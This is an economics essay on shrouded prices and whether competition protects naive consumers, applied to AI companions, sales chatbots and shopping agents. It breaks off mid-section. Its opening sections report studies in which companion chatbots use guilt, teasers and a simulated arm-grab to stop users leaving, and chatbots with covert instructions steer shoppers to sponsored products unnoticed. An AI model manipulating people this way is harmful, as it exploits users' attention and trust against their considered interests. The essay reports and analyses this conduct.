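# Do competitive markets discipline AI systems that exploit consumer biases?

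## How consumer mistakes become profit, and why competition might help

Behavioural industrial organisation, a branch of economics, studies markets in which customers, and sometimes managers, make predictable mistakes. Much of the research concerns whether competition takes away the money a firm can earn from customers' mistakes or pushes every firm to earn it in the same way. The same question now arises with artificial intelligence (AI). Companies use AI systems to sell to consumers, advise them, keep them company and shop for them, and in each case someone may profit from a mistake the consumer is likely to make.

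Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, are an example. Two of them, Chai and Replika, have millions of active users, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). Such apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so longer sessions tend to bring in more revenue. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent 200 goodbyes to each of six popular apps and coded the replies. At five of the apps, 37.4% of replies tried to keep the user from leaving, using tactics such as guilt, hints of something still to come, or pretending to grab the user's arm. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no such replies. The researchers then had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. After a plain farewell, participants sent an average of 0.23 more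 messages and stayed 16 seconds. When the chatbot claimed to have one more thing to say, they sent 3.60 messages and stayed 98 seconds. Curiosity helped explain both the extra time and the extra messages. Anger helped explain the messages but not the time, and enjoyment explained neither.

Users lose only a minute or so, and the audit cannot show whether the companies designed these replies or the models learned them in training. In either case, the app gains time that its users had decided to spend elsewhere.

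### Naive buyers and hidden charges

A naive consumer unknowingly overlooks part of a product's cost or mispredicts their own later behaviour, while a sophisticated consumer foresees the cost or the behaviour and acts on it. Balzer and Young (2026), in *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation*, give the example of a shopper choosing between a loan with fixed repayments and a flexible loan with low minimum repayments and the option to repay early. The flexible loan is cheap for anyone who repays early and expensive for anyone who doesn't. The naive shopper takes it, expecting to repay early, and then makes only the minimum payments. The sophisticated shopper foresees the temptation to pay only the minimum and takes the fixed loan.

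Other mistakes concern the price itself. Hopper began in 2015 as an app that predicted airfares, and later sold travel. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, sued it in July 2026. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) includes a sample booking with a "Total" of $997.85. Customers who swiped to book without scrolling down also paid a $3 tip and $25 for "VIP Support", both preselected by Hopper. The $997.85 is the headline price, which consumers see and compare when choosing. The other $28 is an additional price, a charge that naive consumers ignore when choosing but later bear. An additional price can also take the form of lost quality, time or data, as with the companion apps. Economists call it shrouding when a firm hides an attribute that it could reveal at almost no cost, as Hopper could have done by showing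 both fees on the payment screen. The complaint quotes an internal message that described the VIP fee as "literally 100% of the gross profit that our air business derives". Hopper agreed to pay $35 million to settle the case, according to the FTC.

Exploitation means profiting from a consumer's mistake, at a cost the consumer would reject if they understood it. This last condition distinguishes it from honest persuasion. A traveller who sees the $25, thinks about missed connections and pays has been persuaded, but one who never scrolled down to see it hasn't agreed to it. Balzer and Young also distinguish the depth of exploitation, which is how much each naive consumer loses, from its reach, which is how many consumers remain naive. The two can move in opposite directions because larger losses give consumers more reason to notice them.

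### The additional-price model

In their survey *Behavioral Industrial Organization*, Heidhues and Kőszegi (2018) use a simple model that generalises earlier work by the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson. Two firms sell similar products that cost *c* to supply. Buyers differ in which product they prefer, and *t* measures how much that preference matters to them, so a larger *t* gives each firm more market power. Each firm sets a headline price *f* and an additional price *a*, which has a ceiling. All buyers are naive, meaning that they ignore *a* when they choose a product but still pay it.

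Raising *a* costs a firm no customers, because nobody is looking at it, so both firms set *a* at its maximum. Each customer then brings in a profit of *f* + *a* − *c*. If the rival's headline price is *f*′, the firm's share of buyers is 1/2 + (*f*′ − *f*)/2*t*. A small cut in *f* wins some buyers from the rival and gives up a little revenue on the buyers the firm already had. When both firms charge the same, these two effects balance at the point where the profit per customer equals *t*. Hence

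*f* = *c* + *t* − *a*.

The headline price equals cost *c* plus the normal markup *t* minus the additional price *a*. Including the additional price, the buyer pays *c* + *t* in total, the same amount that buyers who understood everything would have paid.

Suppose, for illustration, that the product costs 100 to supply and is worth 150 to the buyer, the normal markup is 10, and the highest possible additional price is 30. Sophisticated buyers look only at the total, so their whole price can go in the first column.

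| Market | Headline price | Additional price | Total paid | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing firms, sophisticated buyers | 110 | 0 | 110 | 40 |
| Competing firms, naive buyers | 80 | 30 | 110 | 40 |
| Monopolist, sophisticated buyers | 150 | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| Monopolist, naive buyers | 150 | 30 | 180 | −30 |

Heidhues and Kőszegi call the result for competing firms "safety in markets". A naive buyer is worth 30 more to a firm than a sophisticated one, and competing firms bid that 30 away to win the buyer. A monopolist has no reason to bid, so it keeps the 30. Competition therefore helps naive buyers more than sophisticated ones. In the table, it improves naive buyers' position by 70 and sophisticated buyers' by 40.

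The phrase comes from an older and more general paper, *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007), which showed that competition protects people with inconsistent preferences from traders who would otherwise drain their wealth. Laibson's (2018) lecture slides, *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, give an example. A person has 3, 2 and 1 units of consumption for three successive days, gives too much weight to the current day, and wrongly expects to weigh the days more evenly tomorrow. A lone trader can offer two swaps, each of which looks at least as good as what the person has, and leave them with less on every day (2.91, 1.84 and 0.92). The trader keeps the difference. Competing traders offer better terms, and the person ends up with 3, 2 and 1 again.

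Laibson also gives the example of someone who believes that an apple will save their life. They may value it at $10 million, but in a competitive market they pay the same price as everyone else. If they believe that only one farm's apples will work, that farmer can charge them much more. Competition keeps the price down when the mistake is about apples in general, but not when it ties the buyer to one seller.

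Some field evidence roughly fits the model. Heidhues and Kőszegi describe a study of Portuguese driving schools, where every student notices the basic fee but many are unaware of the fees for repeating the exam. The basic fee falls as the number of competing schools rises, but the repeat fees do not. Credit cards fit the model less well. Lawrence Ausubel found in 1991 that card issuers had earned far more than the rest of banking, even though their industry looked competitive. This is hard to reconcile with firms handing back all the money they make from customers' mistakes.

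### What the benchmark takes for granted

The refund is complete only if the headline price can fall far enough to offset the additional price. Hotels probably meet this condition. Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka point out in *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets* that the minibar and the telephone bring in little compared with the cost of the room, so the room rate can fall enough to make up the difference. An AI service that is already free has much less room to cut its price, because zero often acts as a price floor.

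Buyers must also be alike for competition to return the money to those who paid it. Suppose only a share α of them are naive and the rest, the sophisticated buyers, avoid the additional price without effort. A firm now expects to collect α*a* from the average customer, and the headline price settles at *c* + *t* − α*a*. With half the buyers naive, the headline price in the example is 95. Sophisticated buyers pay 95 and naive ones 125. The average is still 110, so consumers as a group still get the money back, but naive buyers subsidize sophisticated ones. Heidhues and Kőszegi cite what one judge called a "reverse Robin Hood exercise" in British banking, where accounts are typically free and overdraft fees fall heavily on a group with markedly lower incomes.

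Another assumption of the model is that collecting the additional price wastes nothing. In practice, firms distort their products to collect it. Lenders push people to borrow too much so that they can collect interest the borrowers did not expect to pay, and casinos serve free drinks. Even when the product is not distorted, a low headline price can cause waste by attracting people who should not buy it. If the product in the example were worth only 80, perfectly competitive firms with no markup would advertise it at 70, and buyers would end up paying 100. They would be 20 worse off than if they had not bought it, even though the low headline price fully refunds the additional price.

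The final assumption is that the ceiling on *a* is fixed, so firms can use a mistake but cannot enlarge it. This is perhaps the hardest assumption to defend for AI. *Integrating Consumer Behaviour Insights in Competition Enforcement* (Bennett, 2022), a background paper for the OECD, describes firms that make prices harder to find, offers harder to compare and contracts harder to leave. It quotes a consultancy that advised banks to adopt price structures unlike their rivals' so that customers could not easily compare them. Online sellers can already run randomised experiments to learn which design sells most. A system that converses with each customer can keep adjusting its approach throughout the sale.

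### How competition could protect consumers

Returning the money is therefore only one form of protection, and an incomplete one. Bennett describes it as a "waterbed" effect, in which profits pushed down in one place come up in another, and thinks it is unlikely to restore consumers' full losses outside special circumstances.

The stronger, traditional hope was that rivals would expose the exploitation. If one firm hides a fee, a rival can point it out and win its customers. That would remove the exploitation itself, but it depends on those customers still being profitable once they know about the fee. They may not be, a problem known as the "curse of debiasing."

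Consumers can also learn about a charge, and then avoid it or switch to another firm. In Balzer and Young's model, people put effort into understanding a contract when the loss they would avoid outweighs the effort. A monopolist that exploits consumers more deeply therefore has fewer left to exploit, so it holds back somewhat, which helps even those who never learn. Learning limits small charges the least, since few people will study a contract to save three dollars.

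Consumers can also use tools such as price comparison websites. Bennett judges that these generally reduce the effect of biases on competition, but Heidhues and Kőszegi are more doubtful. Sellers on one comparison site responded with very low base prices and high surcharges, and an adviser who earns commission from sellers has reason to recommend whatever pays best rather than what suits the consumer.

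### Three roles for AI

AI can enter these markets as the seller's instrument, as the product itself, or as the consumer's agent.

A firm can use AI to sell something other than the AI itself. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports experiments in which 2,012 people shopped through ordinary search or a chatbot. When the chatbot had covert instructions to promote sponsored products, 61.2% of participants chose one, compared with 22.4% under ordinary search placement. The figure was 26.8% when the chatbot only listed sponsored items first, so most of the effect came from the persuasion and little from the chat format. Participants largely failed to notice the persuasion. AI can also help a firm set prices. *FTC says "personalized pricing" based on consumer data could violate the law* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the agency warned businesses that vary prices based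 on their analysis of a customer's personal data.

With a companion app or a general assistant, the AI itself is the product, and the extra burden on the consumer may be lost time, worse advice or giving up personal data. A user who has grown attached to one companion is like the apple buyer who trusts only one farm, so other companies' chatbots, however good, put less pressure on that companion's maker.

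A shopping agent compares, chooses, buys or cancels on the consumer's behalf. It could in principle read every fee on the page and so make a naive consumer behave like a sophisticated one. It is also an intermediary, so Heidhues and Kőszegi's point about commissions applies to it as much as to a human broker.

### Market pressure towards alignment

Here, an AI system is aligned with its users when it serves their considered interests, meaning what they would want if they understood the product and had time to reflect. There is market pressure towards alignment if firms profit most from aligned AI. This is a stronger condition than safety in markets.

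In the numerical example, suppose one of the two firms charges no additional price. Its advertised price must be at least 100 to cover its costs, while its rival advertises 80. Naive buyers see a difference of 20, twice the most that their preference for one product over the other could offset, so they all buy from the rival. The firm with no additional price can't sell anything without losing money. This doesn't leave buyers poorer, because the rival has already lowered its advertised price by the hidden 30, but each firm's most profitable product is the one with the largest hidden charge. More competition lowers *t*, and with it the total that buyers pay, but doesn't change *a*.

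A discount can make up for a hidden fee. It is less clear what discount would make up for an evening that a companion app's user had meant to spend on something else, especially if the app was already free.

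## Why rivals do not expose hidden charges

An honest firm that loses naive buyers to rivals with lower headline prices could tell those buyers about the rivals' hidden charges. Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, explained why this often fails. In their model, a firm can tell all of a rival's customers about a hidden charge, at no cost to itself, and still win none of them over.

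Firms hide some prices that they could easily show. Over the life of an inkjet printer, its cartridges cost about ten times as much as the printer. Yet only 3% of owners in a 2003 study by the economist Robert Hall said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the printer. Hewlett-Packard's website put that cost more clicks away from a printer's home page than any other information about the printer. In a survey for the UK Treasury, about half of bank customers said they did not know their bank's charges at all.

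### Why informed buyers would force disclosure

If every buyer were sophisticated, hiding a price would backfire. Buyers who couldn't find the price of ink would assume it was high, since a firm with cheap ink would want to advertise it. The firm with the cheapest ink would therefore publish its price. Buyers would then expect even higher prices from the remaining firms, so the cheapest of those would publish too, and so on until only the most expensive firm had nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this process unravelling.

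Unravelling depends on buyers noticing that something is missing. A naive buyer who isn't thinking about ink infers nothing when a firm doesn't publish the ink's price. This distinguishes Gabaix and Laibson's model from older ones in which buyers are rational but find it costly to search. Those models can also produce high add-on prices, but in them firms publish their prices once publishing is cheap. Gabaix and Laibson's model can explain why prices are hidden even on a website, where adding another line of text costs almost nothing.

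### How the model works

Each firm first sets a headline price and an additional price for an add-on, such as parking at a hotel. It also decides whether to shroud the additional price or advertise it for free. The additional price has a cap because above some level customers would complain, leave or find a last-minute way to avoid it, or the law would stop the firm.

Buyers then choose a firm. Sophisticated buyers always take the add-on into account, and if they can't see its price, they correctly expect the firm to charge the maximum. Naive buyers think about the add-on only if they see its price. When a firm advertises that price, some naive buyers notice and then behave like sophisticated buyers towards every firm, including those that don't advertise theirs.

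At this stage, anyone who expects a high additional price can also arrange to avoid it. A hotel guest can bring a mobile phone instead of using the hotel's telephone, or take taxis instead of paying to park a rental car. These alternatives require money or effort worth less than the cap on the additional price.

Finally, buyers see the add-on's price. Those who made other arrangements skip the add-on, and everyone else pays for it. A naive guest pays for parking because they learn its price only on arrival, when they have already brought the car.

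### The hotel that told the truth

Gabaix and Laibson illustrate the model with a Hilton room that costs $100 to supply. Each guest ends up spending $20 on add-ons, which for simplicity cost Hilton nothing. All guests are naive and competition leaves no profit, so Hilton advertises the room at $80.

A rival chain called Transparent charges $100 with free add-ons and tells Hilton's guests that add-ons will raise their $80 bill to $100. A guest who learns this can book the $80 room at Hilton and avoid the add-ons, which takes $10 worth of trouble. That total of $90 is less than Transparent's $100, so the guest stays with Hilton. The campaign saves the guest $10 and costs Hilton $20, but Transparent gains nothing.

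The curse of debiasing is that teaching customers about a hidden charge makes them less profitable and does not necessarily bring them to the firm that taught them. Neither Hilton nor Transparent therefore has a reason to educate Hilton's guests.

The same thing can happen with financial products. Chase, a US bank, offered 0% interest on balances that customers transferred from other credit cards. It applied their payments to those balances first, so new purchases could accrue interest at a higher rate. Someone who understood this could transfer a balance, never buy anything with the card, and get a free loan. A competitor that explained the trap would have shown customers how to get that loan from Chase. A mutual fund company that told investors that stock picking doesn't work and that they should look at fees would likewise send them to index funds, which earn it very little.

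### When some guests already know

Most markets contain both naive and sophisticated buyers. If 60% of guests are naive, the add-ons bring in an average of $12 per guest (60% of $20), and competition pushes the room rate down to $88. Naive guests then pay $108 in total. Sophisticated guests pay $88 and avoid the add-ons with effort equivalent to $10, for a total of $98, so Transparent, which charges $100, still attracts none of the guests it educates.

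If only 40% of guests are naive, the add-ons bring in $8 per guest and the room has to sell for $92. Sophisticated guests would then bear $102, so Transparent becomes the better choice for them. The table gives the prices needed at each share of naive guests if every hotel hid its add-ons.

| Naive guests | Room rate | Naive guest pays | Sophisticated guest bears | Honest rival at $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
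| 80% | $84 | $104 | $94 | Attracts nobody |
| 60% | $88 | $108 | $98 | Attracts nobody |
| 50% | $90 | $110 | $100 | Ties |
| 40% | $92 | $112 | $102 | Wins educated guests |
| 20% | $96 | $116 | $106 | Wins educated guests |

The low room rate is a cross-subsidy from naive guests to sophisticated ones. If 60% of guests are naive, the hotel earns $8 on each naive guest and loses $12 on each sophisticated one. It would like to turn the sophisticated guests away, but it can't identify them when they book, and a higher room rate would drive off the naive guests as well. Gabaix and Laibson therefore describe firms as exploiting naive customers, and sophisticated customers as exploiting firms.

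Educating only some of the guests can make the rest worse off. When the naive share falls from 80% to 60%, the remaining naive guests pay $108 instead of $104, because fewer people are left to fund the low room rate. Average waste also rises from $2 to $4 per guest, because more guests go to $10 of trouble to avoid services that cost nothing to provide. The waste disappears only when few enough guests are naive for hotels to disclose their charges.

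Sarver's lecture slides on the model, *Shrouded Attributes* (2024), add a point from the economist Botond Kőszegi. No consumers believe they are naive, so they all think they benefit from the cross-subsidy. The people who pay for it are therefore unlikely to ask for a change.

### Where the threshold lies

The table suggests a threshold of 50%, and a short calculation explains it. Let α be the share of naive buyers, *a* the highest possible additional price and *e* the cost of avoiding the add-on. A firm that hides the additional price collects *a* from naive buyers only, an average of α*a* per customer. A firm that shows the price can sell the add-on to everyone, but for no more than *e*, because informed buyers would rather avoid it than pay more. Hiding therefore brings in more money when α*a* is greater than *e*, or

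α > *e*/*a*.

In the hotel example, *e*/*a* is 10/20, or one half.

This comparison also determines whether an honest rival can enter the market. The rival does best by selling the add-ons openly for $10. Suppose 40% of guests are naive and other hotels charge $92 for a room. The rival can charge $91 plus $10 for the add-ons. Informed guests prefer this $101 total to the $102 they would bear elsewhere, and guests who missed the advertising see only that the rival's room is $1 cheaper. The rival attracts everyone and earns $1 per guest. If 60% of guests were naive, the rival would have to charge less than $88 for a room and would lose money even with the extra $10.

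The first proposition in Gabaix and Laibson gives the same threshold. Above it, there is an equilibrium in which firms hide the additional price and set it at the cap. The headline price is *c* + *t* − α*a*, as in the earlier model with two kinds of buyer, where *c* is the cost of the product and *t* the normal markup. Below the threshold, firms disclose an additional price of *e* and charge a headline price of *c* + *t* − *e*. Profit per customer is *t* in both cases, so firms as a group earn nothing extra from hiding the charge. But while the others hide it, a firm that disclosed it would earn less.

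If the add-on costs something to supply, that cost reduces the profit from both open and hidden sales. Sarver gives the general threshold as the avoidance cost minus the supply cost, divided by the cap minus the supply cost. If the hotel's add-ons cost $5 to provide, the threshold falls from one half to one third, because selling them openly earns $5 per guest instead of $10, while selling them to an unsuspecting guest earns $15 instead of $20.

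When a fee is charged repeatedly, customers can learn to avoid it, so a larger share of them must start out naive for banks to keep hiding it. Suppose a bank can charge a $20 fee in each of 12 months and customers can avoid it for $10 a month. If naive customers pay for nine months before they catch on, banks can keep hiding the fee only if more than two thirds of customers start out naive. If they catch on after five months, banks can't keep hiding it even if all customers start out naive.

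### Shapiro's objection

The economist Carl Shapiro argued in 1995 that competition would solve the problem. He considered equipment makers that sell a machine cheaply and then charge too much for parts and service. Expensive parts lead customers to use too few of them or go to trouble to avoid them. A manufacturer could remove this waste by raising the price of its machine, cutting the price of its parts, and telling buyers that the total was no higher than elsewhere. It would then share the savings with its customers. Shapiro concluded that manufacturers had "a direct incentive to eliminate even the small inefficiency" that poor information caused.

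In Gabaix and Laibson's hotel example, each sophisticated guest wastes $10 avoiding the add-ons, which an honest hotel could save them. But when 60% of guests are naive, each sophisticated guest also receives a $12 discount, paid for by the naive guests, that the honest hotel can't match. Gabaix and Laibson divide the discount by the waste and predict that firms will hide a charge when the ratio is above one. The ratio is 1.2 in this example, but would be 0.8 if 40% of guests were naive. They suggest that researchers could calculate this ratio for different markets and check whether firms hide more where it is higher. A single product may have several such ratios, so a hotel might advertise its free parking and stay quiet about its telephone charges.

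Shapiro's argument does hold when everyone bears the waste and knowing about it does not help them avoid it. Heidhues and Kőszegi set out this case formally. Suppose that no guest can avoid the $20 in add-ons and that collecting the money costs the hotel $6, perhaps in staff time. Competing hotels would charge $86 for the room, and guests would pay $106 in total. A rival that explained this and charged $103 for everything would save each guest $3 and earn $3 per guest.

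The disagreement is therefore about what buyers can do once they know about a charge. If they can avoid it cheaply and keep the low headline price, they have little reason to switch to a rival. Heidhues and Kőszegi note that firms are more likely to educate consumers when a charge costs more to avoid. Rivals thus have the least reason to expose the charges that are cheapest to avoid, which are also the ones consumers would benefit most from knowing about.

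Competitors have little reason to expose some of the tactics that AI companies could use. For example, a companion app's user who learns why the chatbot always sends another message when they say goodbye can easily close the app without reading it, and still keep a companion they like. A competitor that explained the tactic would therefore improve its rival's product. Advertising inside a chatbot's answers is harder for users to ignore, which may help explain why rivals have campaigned against it.

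### Other reasons to stay silent

Some charges are unavoidable, such as the "resort fees" that many hotels add to the room rate. The curse of debiasing does not apply to these charges, because informed guests pay them like everyone else and are just as profitable. Gabaix and Laibson nevertheless find that the charges stay hidden as long as some buyers remain naive. If Hilton advertises $80 and adds an unavoidable $20 fee, an honest hotel that advertises $100 only ties with it among informed guests and loses all the naive ones.

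A tie is much easier to break than a $10 disadvantage, and a little waste in collecting the fee would be enough. But commissions may give hotels a reason to keep the fee separate. Hotels told the FTC that resort fees reduce the commissions they pay to online travel agents. If so, a hotel that put everything into its room rate would pay more commission than its rivals. The FTC's 2017 economic analysis of resort fees concluded that separating the fee from the room rate, without first disclosing the total, probably harms consumers by making hotels harder to compare.

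A firm that discloses hidden charges may also drive buyers out of the market. Someone who prints ten pages a day at 10 cents a page will spend $1,460 over four years, and a person about to buy a $50 printer might decide against it on hearing this. Buyers may also become wary only of the firm that warned them. Gabaix and Laibson assume that a guest who learns about add-ons at one hotel will ask about them everywhere, but if the guest worries only about the hotel that raised the subject, that hotel has more to lose by being honest.

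Firms also have reasons to disclose add-ons. If customers differ in which add-ons they want and firms differ in which they offer, firms will advertise them to attract the customers who want them. The model also leaves out reputation. Ian Ayres and Barry Nalebuff argued in 2003 that some firms charge high add-on prices out of shortsightedness, and would earn more in the long run by being known for fair ones. On that view, hidden charges are partly a mistake by the firms, and a better-run competitor could profit by avoiding it.

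People outside the market can also educate consumers. In a field experiment by James Choi and colleagues that Gabaix and Laibson cite, MBA students avoided mutual funds with high fees only when the researchers pointed the fees out. Consumer magazines can do this too, but non-profit ones may lack money, and commercial publishers have their own interests. Personal finance magazines, for example, tend to recommend active investing, which gives readers a reason to keep buying them.

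Financial advisers who earn commission are less dependable. Heidhues and Kőszegi describe a model by the economist Takeshi Murooka in which such advisers choose whether to explain a hidden charge. They stay silent when the charge is large, because it funds a large commission. Clients pay for that commission, so they end up worse off than if advisers had been unable to explain the charge.

### What online auctions show

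Auctions are a good place to study how buyers treat a separate charge, because researchers can infer from the bids how much buyers allowed for it. In *A Test of the Revenue Equivalence Theorem using Field Experiments on eBay*, Hossain and Morgan ran 80 auctions, half for music CDs and half for Xbox games, and divided the same minimum total differently between the opening bid and the shipping charge. The split would not matter to bidders who added the two together, but higher shipping charges could bring in more money overall.

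Brown, Hossain and Morgan (2010), in *Shrouded Attributes and Information Suppression*, used field and natural experiments in online auctions to study what happens when sellers hide the shipping charge. In one part of the work, described in the Christian Science Monitor's *Why we do what we do on eBay*, the researchers auctioned iPods on Yahoo's Taiwanese site with different opening prices, shipping fees and degrees of disclosure. Increasing a hidden shipping charge raised the seller's revenue, but when the charge was low, the seller earned more by disclosing it. Average revenue in the iPod auctions was 3% lower when the fee was hidden. Changes in the number of bidders did not explain the results.

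We would expect the first of these findings if some bidders were naive, but it doesn't prove that they were. A bidder who assumed a typical fee instead of looking it up would also overpay when the fee was unusually high. Sellers benefited from disclosing a low charge, which suggests that other bidders were suspicious when a seller didn't state the charge, and bid less as a result. This suspicion drives unravelling by giving honest sellers a reason to publish their own fees.

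The experiments did not test what happens when a seller exposes a rival's fees. They varied a seller's own charge and whether bidders could easily see it. Even if one seller did warn another's customers, the curse of debiasing would not arise in these auctions, because a winning bidder can't avoid the shipping charge by making other arrangements. The model depends heavily on when one firm's honesty makes buyers understand the whole market and when one firm's obscurity is enough to confuse them, but Heidhues and Kőszegi knew of no research on this question in 2018.

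The early auction experiments also covered very few products. *Learning from Seller Experiments in Online Markets* (Einav, Kuchler and colleagues, 2011) used eBay's records to find 6,655 cases in which a seller had listed the same item several times with different shipping fees, a total of 117,202 listings. For each extra dollar of shipping, the auction price fell by only 70 to 80 cents. A 2012 revision of the paper put the figure at about 82 cents. Buyers therefore allow for most of the charge, but sellers keep roughly a fifth of any increase.

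Honest sellers could also gain, since free shipping raised the auction price by about $3 in the first version and by more than $2 in the second. Einav and colleagues concluded that sellers charging less than about $10 for shipping could earn more by either dropping the charge or raising it. Part of the gain from free shipping probably came from eBay, which placed those listings higher in its search results. Until shortly before the study, eBay had also encouraged sellers to shift some of the price into shipping, because it took commission only on the sale price. A marketplace's rules can thus change how much sellers gain from honest pricing, even if the buyers and sellers stay the same.

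### What laboratory markets show

Whether a firm hides a charge also depends on what it expects its rivals to do, so the same market can settle into either hiding or disclosure. Suppose 60% of hotel guests are naive and advertising reaches half of them. If every hotel hides its add-ons, none gains by disclosing them. But if all the others disclose, only 30% of guests remain naive. That is below the 50% threshold, so a hotel does better to disclose too.

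In *Consumer Myopia, Competition and the Incentives to Unshroud Add-on Information*, Wenzel (2014) argues that disclosure becomes more likely as the number of firms grows. Gabaix and Laibson assume that one firm's advertising educates as many people as ten firms' would, but in Wenzel's model, each additional firm that discloses its charges reaches some naive buyers whom the others missed. For example, if each hotel's advertising reaches 20% of naive guests, four hotels that disclose leave only 41% of them uninformed. A fifth hotel would then have no reason to hide its charges, even if every guest had started out naive.

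Adding firms doesn't remove the equilibrium in which every firm hides its charge, because a hotel whose rivals all hide theirs faces the same calculation as before. But Wenzel argues that hiding becomes riskier. A firm that discloses can count on earning *e* from each customer's add-on, while a firm that hides its charge does well only if few rivals disclose, and with more rivals there are more who might.

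*Shrouding Add‐On Information* (Normann and Wenzel, 2019) tested the effect of competition in the laboratory. Participants acted as sellers of a product with an add-on. They set the price of the main product and could take an action that had the effects of hiding the add-on. In theory, both hiding and disclosing were stable outcomes. The add-on was often hidden in markets with two sellers but not in markets with four. Sellers did not hide it more often when they met the same rivals repeatedly.

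The result fits Wenzel's prediction and offers some hope that competition can encourage disclosure, at least where hiding and disclosing are both stable outcomes. It is evidence about how sellers respond to the model's incentives. It doesn't show whether real customers, once they understood a hidden charge, would move to the honest seller or stay for the lower headline price, because the experimenters built the effects of shrouding into the game.

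## When more competition means more exploitation

In Normann and Wenzel's laboratory markets, sellers hid an add-on less often when there were four of them than when there were two. But extra sellers may not help naive buyers, and may even leave them worse off, if the headline price can't fall any further, if a new hidden charge earns more than a better product, or if sellers can make their prices hard to compare.

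### When the headline price cannot fall

*Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2017) models firms that sell identical products to naive buyers. As in the hotel example, any firm can reveal every firm's additional price at no cost. But here the headline price has a floor. Buyers also can't avoid the additional price even if they know about it, so the curse of debiasing doesn't arise.

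Suppose the product costs 10 to supply and the highest possible additional price is also 10. Without a floor on the headline price, firms bid it down to 0, and buyers pay 10 in total. With a floor of 8, buyers pay 18 and firms make a profit of 8 on each customer. If four equal firms share the market, each earns 2 per consumer in the market.

To undercut its rivals, a firm must now lower its additional price and tell buyers that this price exists. Buyers then learn that this firm is cheaper, but also that every firm is more expensive than they thought. If the product is worth less than 18 to them, they will buy only if the firm cuts its total price to what the product is worth. If it is worth 15, the firm can charge 15, win the whole market and earn 5 per consumer. That is more than the 2 it earns by keeping the additional price hidden, so it reveals it. If the product is worth 11, the firm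 would earn only 1 by revealing the additional price, so it keeps it hidden.

In general, let *f* be the price floor, *a* the highest additional price, *c* the cost, *v* the product's value to the buyer, *u* the value of not buying, and *s* a firm's share of the market. All the firms can profitably stay silent if, for each of them,

*s*(*f* + *a* − *c*) ≥ *v* − *u* − *c*.

The left side is what a firm earns by staying silent, and the right side is the most it could earn from informed buyers. In the example, *u* is zero.

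When there are more firms, each has a smaller *s*. Ten equal firms earn only 0.8 each by staying silent, so exposing the charge is more profitable even at a value of 11.

| Value to buyer | Buyer's loss if firms stay silent | Earned by exposing the charge | Equal firms needed before one exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 12 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 11 | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| 10.50 | 7.50 | 0.50 | 17 |
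| 9 | 9 | −1 | No number is enough |

Once a firm exposes the charge, firms compete on the total price, which falls to 10. So if a product is worth clearly more than it costs, enough new rivals will end the deception. Sophisticated buyers also help, because they won't pay 18 for something worth 11, so silent firms earn money only from naive buyers. With four firms and a value of 11, exposing the charge pays once more than half of buyers are sophisticated.

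This hopeful result depends on one firm being able to inform everyone for free. Heidhues and colleagues call that assumption unrealistically extreme, and find that deception is more likely if informing buyers costs money or reaches only some of them. The model also assumes that firms make all their choices at once. In a real market, rivals could cut their prices soon after one firm exposed the charge, and a firm that expected this would have less reason to expose it.

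Free AI products face a price floor of zero, and price floors can also arise in other ways. US law stops mutual funds from favouring new investors over existing ones, so a fund can't pay new investors to join. A credit card company that paid people to take its card would attract many who then never used it. Heidhues and Kőszegi add that a very low price can make buyers suspect a catch. Firms that fear this set higher headline prices and keep money that competition would otherwise have returned to more trusting buyers.

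### Products that survive because they are bad

In the last row of the table, the product costs 10 to supply but is worth only 9. No informed buyer would pay enough to cover its cost, so no firm can gain by informing buyers, however many firms there are. Sophisticated buyers avoid the product and put no pressure on its price. Heidhues and colleagues conclude that if many firms have entered an industry and still hide their charges, their product is probably wasteful.

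Extra firms can make this worse even though each naive buyer still pays 18. The profit of 8 per customer attracts new firms, which spend money on entering the market and advertising. Those costs may use up all the profit, so neither buyers nor firms benefit from the hidden charge.

A useful product can end up in the same position if a better one appears. Take the product worth 15, which four firms would sell honestly for 10. Suppose firms can also sell a product with no hidden charge that costs 10 to supply and is worth 16. Competition sets its price at 10, so buyers gain 6. If firms hide the additional price on the older product, naive buyers see a headline price of 8 and expect a gain of 7. They choose it, pay 18 and lose 3. A firm can no longer profit by exposing the charge, because informed buyers would switch to the better product unless the older one were priced below 9, which is less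 than it costs to supply. The better product thus makes it possible to exploit naive buyers who would otherwise have got a fair deal.

Heidhues and colleagues apply this to mutual funds. Competition leaves so little profit in cheap index funds that a company selling them gains little by teaching investors about fees. A company that can run index funds more cheaply than its rivals has more reason to teach them. In the example, a firm with a quarter of the hidden-charge business would inform buyers only if its cost advantage on the better product exceeded 2. This may explain why Vanguard, which specialises in index funds, has made some limited effort to educate investors.

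The economists go further and infer that actively managed funds are inferior products. They argue that if these funds were better than index funds, one of them would lower its fees and explain why fees matter. But this inference also assumes that explaining fees costs little. If it costs a lot, funds could stay silent about their fees even when their product is good.

### Inventing charges instead of better products

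*Exploitative Innovation* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2016) compares a firm's incentive to invent hidden charges with its incentive to improve its product. In the model, one firm can invest in either, and its rivals may be able to copy the result.

If the headline price can fall freely, finding a way to raise hidden charges is as profitable as improving the product, and either is profitable only to the extent that rivals can't copy it. Suppose a product costs $100 to make and firms can add a hidden charge of $50. One firm then invents a way to charge $70, and its rivals copy enough of it to charge $60. The rivals cut their headline price to $40. The inventor sets its own headline price slightly lower, wins every customer and makes almost $10 on each. It would earn the same amount from an improvement that made its own product worth $20 more to customers and its rivals' products worth $10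 more. If rivals could copy either innovation completely, the inventor would earn nothing from it.

A price floor changes this. In the four-firm example with a floor of 8 and a product worth 11, one firm finds a way to raise the hidden charge from 10 to 12, and the others copy it. The headline price can't fall, so the first firm now earns 2.5 per consumer in the market instead of 2.

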